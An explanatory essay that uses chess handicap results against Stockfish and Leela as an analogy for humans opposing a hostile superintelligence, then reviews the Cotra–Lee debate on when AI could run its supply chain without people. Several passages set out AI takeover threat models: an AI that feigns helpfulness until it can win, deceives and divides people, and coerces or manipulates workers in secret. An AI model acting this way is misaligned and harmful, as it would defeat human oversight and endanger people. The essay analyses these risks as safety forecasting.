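titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, played against Stockfish 14, a program with an estimated Elo rating of 3,549. The best human player, Magnus Carlsen, had 2,853, and titotal puts his own rating at about 1,100. If one player's rating is *d* points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

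Here *d* is 2,449, so titotal should win about one game in 1.3 million when the sides are equal. He wanted to know how many pieces Stockfish would have to give up before he could win. (Chess players call such a handicap "odds". A player who gives queen odds starts without a queen.)

Chess players commonly count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. A full side, not counting the king, is worth 39 points.

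| Stockfish's missing pieces | Points, titotal against Stockfish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| one knight | 39 to 36 | titotal lost every game he tried |
| one rook | 39 to 34 | one win in about 50 games |
| two bishops | 39 to 33 | two wins in four games |
| queen | 39 to 30 | one loss in ten games |

titotal started with an extra queen, which gave him 30% more material than Stockfish. He avoided complicated positions and exchanged pieces whenever he could. Once each side had lost its bishops and knights, he had 27 points to 18, which is 50% more. If both sides then lost their rooks, he would have 17 to 8, more than twice as much. Stockfish also had fewer ways to trick him with fewer pieces on the board.

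A resource helps only if its owner can use it before the contest is decided. In titotal's games against Stockfish, an extra rook was worth much less than the standard five points, because a rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game. Until then, titotal was in effect playing on equal terms, and by the time the rook could move freely he had usually lost something else.

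An extra piece also helps a strong player more than a weak one. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose the knight.

titotal draws a modest conclusion. Writers such as Robert Miles have compared fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster, where the details don't matter because the amateur will lose anyway. titotal replies that the amateur can win if he has enough extra pieces. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have all the world's armies on their side while the AI still needed people to supply its electricity. He admits that the experiment can't tell us how large an advantage people would need.

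### Engines built for a handicap

Commenters on the forum LessWrong found a weakness in the experiment in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. Stockfish's developers had optimised it for ordinary chess, where it does well by assuming that its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, this assumption leads it to rate every move as losing, so it doesn't favour moves that set traps. A strong human player in the same position keeps the game complicated and waits for a mistake. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura deliberately gave up his queen in game after game on chess.com and still reached a rating of about 2,500 there.

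Developers have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, another very strong engine, to play with missing pieces by training special neural networks and changing how it searches for moves. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that with the older search method, more searching improved Leela's handicap play only up to a point. Beyond that, Leela began to choose moves like those of an ordinary top engine, which are worse when pieces are missing. A realistic idea of the opponent was more useful than further calculation. The new search method addressed this problem and raised Leela's rating against people online by another 150 points.

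Leela's results are far better than Stockfish's. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost 14–2 in blitz (games of a few minutes) when Leela started without a knight. Leela then started without a rook instead, and he lost again, 9.5–4.5, although he had the advantage of moving first in eight of the 14 games.

People did better in slower games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports an event on 29 November 2025 in which each person had 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds for every move. Leela started 31 games without one of its rooks, against players with an average rating of 2,166. It won 18, drew eight and lost five. Many of the players were young and probably better than their ratings. Even with an extra rook, people needed to play almost perfectly to win. Every person who won scored at least 97% for accuracy in Stockfish's analysis,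 and some people lost with 90 to 92%.

The most recent challenge was harder for Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela played without its queen and the human without one knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 fast games, against international masters and a grandmaster. Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, then allowed each player three minutes plus one second a move. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

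| Handicap | Speed | Human opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| knight | blitz | Nakamura | won 14–2 |
| rook | blitz | Nakamura | won 9.5–4.5 |
| rook | blitz | top-50 grandmasters | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| rook | 90 minutes | average rating 2,166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| queen for a knight | blitz | masters and grandmasters | lost overall only to Xiong |

These results undermine titotal's measurement of what a queen is worth. In March 2025 Kaufman estimated that, in blitz against Leela, a typical player given an extra queen would come out ahead if rated 2,400 and behind if rated 2,300. If the break-even point is 2,350, the rating formula gives a player rated 1,100 an expected score of less than one point in 1,300 games. titotal, given the same extra queen, scored about 90% against Stockfish. That is a very large difference, although the formula is unreliable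 for such large rating gaps and he might do better in a slow game.

His more general conclusion still holds. Missing pieces still weaken Leela a great deal, and many masters can beat it when it has no queen. If it had only a king, the chess equivalent of a barren place, it couldn't win at all, since a lone king can never give checkmate. Between these cases, the amount of material needed to outweigh a given skill depended heavily on whether the stronger player had prepared for the handicap. Someone who judged by Stockfish in 2023 would have badly underestimated what a handicapped engine could do.

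The time limit also made a large difference. Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 in blitz without a rook, but only 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Its human opponents used the extra time to work through the complications.

### Where the chess comparison fails

Some differences between chess and the world favour a superintelligence. Chess players take turns, so an engine that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person still has to wait for the person to move. A superintelligence could keep acting while people decided what to do. It could also hide that there was a contest at all, which a chess engine can't do, and a hostile AI would have good reason to seem helpful until it was confident of winning. As several commenters noted, titotal's assumption that people discover the AI early is therefore a big one.

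An AI could also hire some of the people opposing it, deceive others and set them against one another, whereas chess pieces never change sides. No single person directs all of humanity's armies and power stations, and people might disagree about whether there was any danger. Chess players mostly lose material during a game, but an AI can build or buy more resources, so a small holding at the start need not stay small.

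Other differences favour people. Everything on a chessboard is visible, but a superintelligence can't deduce the location of every military bunker and submarine from first principles. People's advantage in resources could also be far greater than an extra queen. And Leela's relatives had played over a million handicap games by December 2025, which gave their developers plenty of chances to see what worked, whereas an AI couldn't practise taking control of the real world over and over.

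One commenter compares chess with noughts and crosses, in which a careful child can always force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Extra intelligence helps more in games with more options, and the world has more options than any game. Intelligence can therefore probably overcome a larger handicap in the world than in chess, but nobody knows how to convert a handicap in chess pieces into an equivalent shortage of real resources, such as power stations.

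### The jobs that still need people

Even a very successful AI would need somebody to keep its computers running. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes self-sufficiency as a milestone that is easier to forecast than "artificial general intelligence", a term with many competing definitions. To be self-sufficient, AIs would have to be able to go on copying themselves indefinitely even if every human died tomorrow. They would have to control their whole industrial supply chain, including the robots that work in it.

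AIs able to operate power stations would still need robots to do the work. If people had never built those robots, the AIs might not manage to build them before the electricity failed.

Lee and Cotra debated the idea in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation for the magazine Asterisk, and mentioned many jobs that people still do.

| Industry | Examples of work that needs people | What makes it hard to automate |
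|---|---|---|
| Power | building and maintaining power stations | varied physical work at many sites |
| Chip-making | repairing machines and finding the right settings | knowledge that only the staff have |
| Mining | dealing with whatever the machines can't | somebody has to be at that particular mine |
| Networks | climbing poles and crawling through narrow spaces to connect cables | awkward places, each one different |
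| Factories | carrying parts between machines, unloading lorries | a person is cheaper for the last step |

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. If the figure is 50 million, automating 99% of that work would still leave 500,000 people, and getting down to 5,000 would require automating 99.99%. Lee expects companies to automate most of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, so the machines could continue to depend on human labour for the last 1% for a long time.

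Chip factories show how hard the remainder may be. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things about particular machines that they have never written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on such work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the manuals, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. A superintelligence would presumably learn faster than Lee's replacement engineers, but each failed attempt would still use up wafers and time.

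### When the robots might be ready

Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years and might come within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

They disagree partly about why humanoid robots aren't more useful. Both accept that companies already make them, and Cotra puts output at thousands or tens of thousands. She suspects the robots mainly lack good enough software. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Robots can dance, but they have trouble picking up a fragile object without crushing it. A human hand can do this because it has many touch sensors and can adjust its grip very precisely. Cotra accepts that this might be a serious limit and would like to know whether anyone could build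 an excellent robot hand for $100 million.

Even a perfect robot hand wouldn't be enough if it kept breaking. The number of robots at work is roughly the number made each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. Factories that made a million robots a year would keep ten million at work if each lasted ten years, but only about 19,000 if each lasted a week. Lee considers cost and repair more serious obstacles than most people realise. He gives the example of Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots were already delivering lunches at a university he visited six years before the debate. The robots worked well and needed no great breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere.

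Growth in production matters just as much. If companies made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, they would make about ten million in total over a decade. If production doubled every three years, the recent pace for robots according to Epoch AI, they would make only about 350,000. Cotra's forecast requires growth closer to the faster rate, unless specialised machines do most of the work or a superintelligence finds a way to do without robots, perhaps by using tiny machines based on biology.

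Cotra expects the AI industry to automate quickly because it likes new technology and faces little regulation. She thinks bureaucracy and habit would delay adoption there by no more than a couple of years once AIs had the necessary abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption would suggest a longer delay. Cotra may be right about the AI companies but too optimistic about the mines and power companies that supply them, which are under less pressure to change.

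In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Cotra also described how AIs might become self-sufficient by first relying on human labour. According to a summary, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, she expects that in the early 2030s AIs will surpass the best human experts at any task that can be done on a remote computer. They could then use human labour to build robots, and within another one or two years run chip factories, repairs and mines without people.

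Neither forecaster has worked out the chain of industries in detail, and their estimates rest largely on judgement. Cotra wants someone to map which steps people do now and track how the number of those steps shrinks. Lee would change his mind if humanoid robots became much more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair. More specialised robots alone would persuade him less, because they tend to leave the last part of a job to a person.

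### Influence comes earlier than independence

Cotra points out that an AI that wiped out humanity before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy itself. An AI's dependence on people could last for decades if Lee is right. But it wouldn't prevent the AI from starting to control them, just as depending on others for food and fuel hasn't stopped kings and presidents from ruling.

Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. She thinks it could also become self-sufficient by manipulating or forcing people to build what it needed, possibly in secret. Lee accepts a version of this in principle. He can imagine an AI making all of a society's important decisions while people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with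 it.

Because people and the AI would depend on each other, both would have some power. Power-station workers could switch an AI off if enough of them agreed to, but the AI might control their wages, their information or their own supply of electricity. An AI that needs tens of millions of people has to keep a large part of society willing to cooperate. Lee thinks an AI would need many workers because the work is spread over so many places, and rejects Cotra's suggestion that a few thousand might be enough. If Cotra is right, a small group of volunteers or prisoners could keep the machines running.
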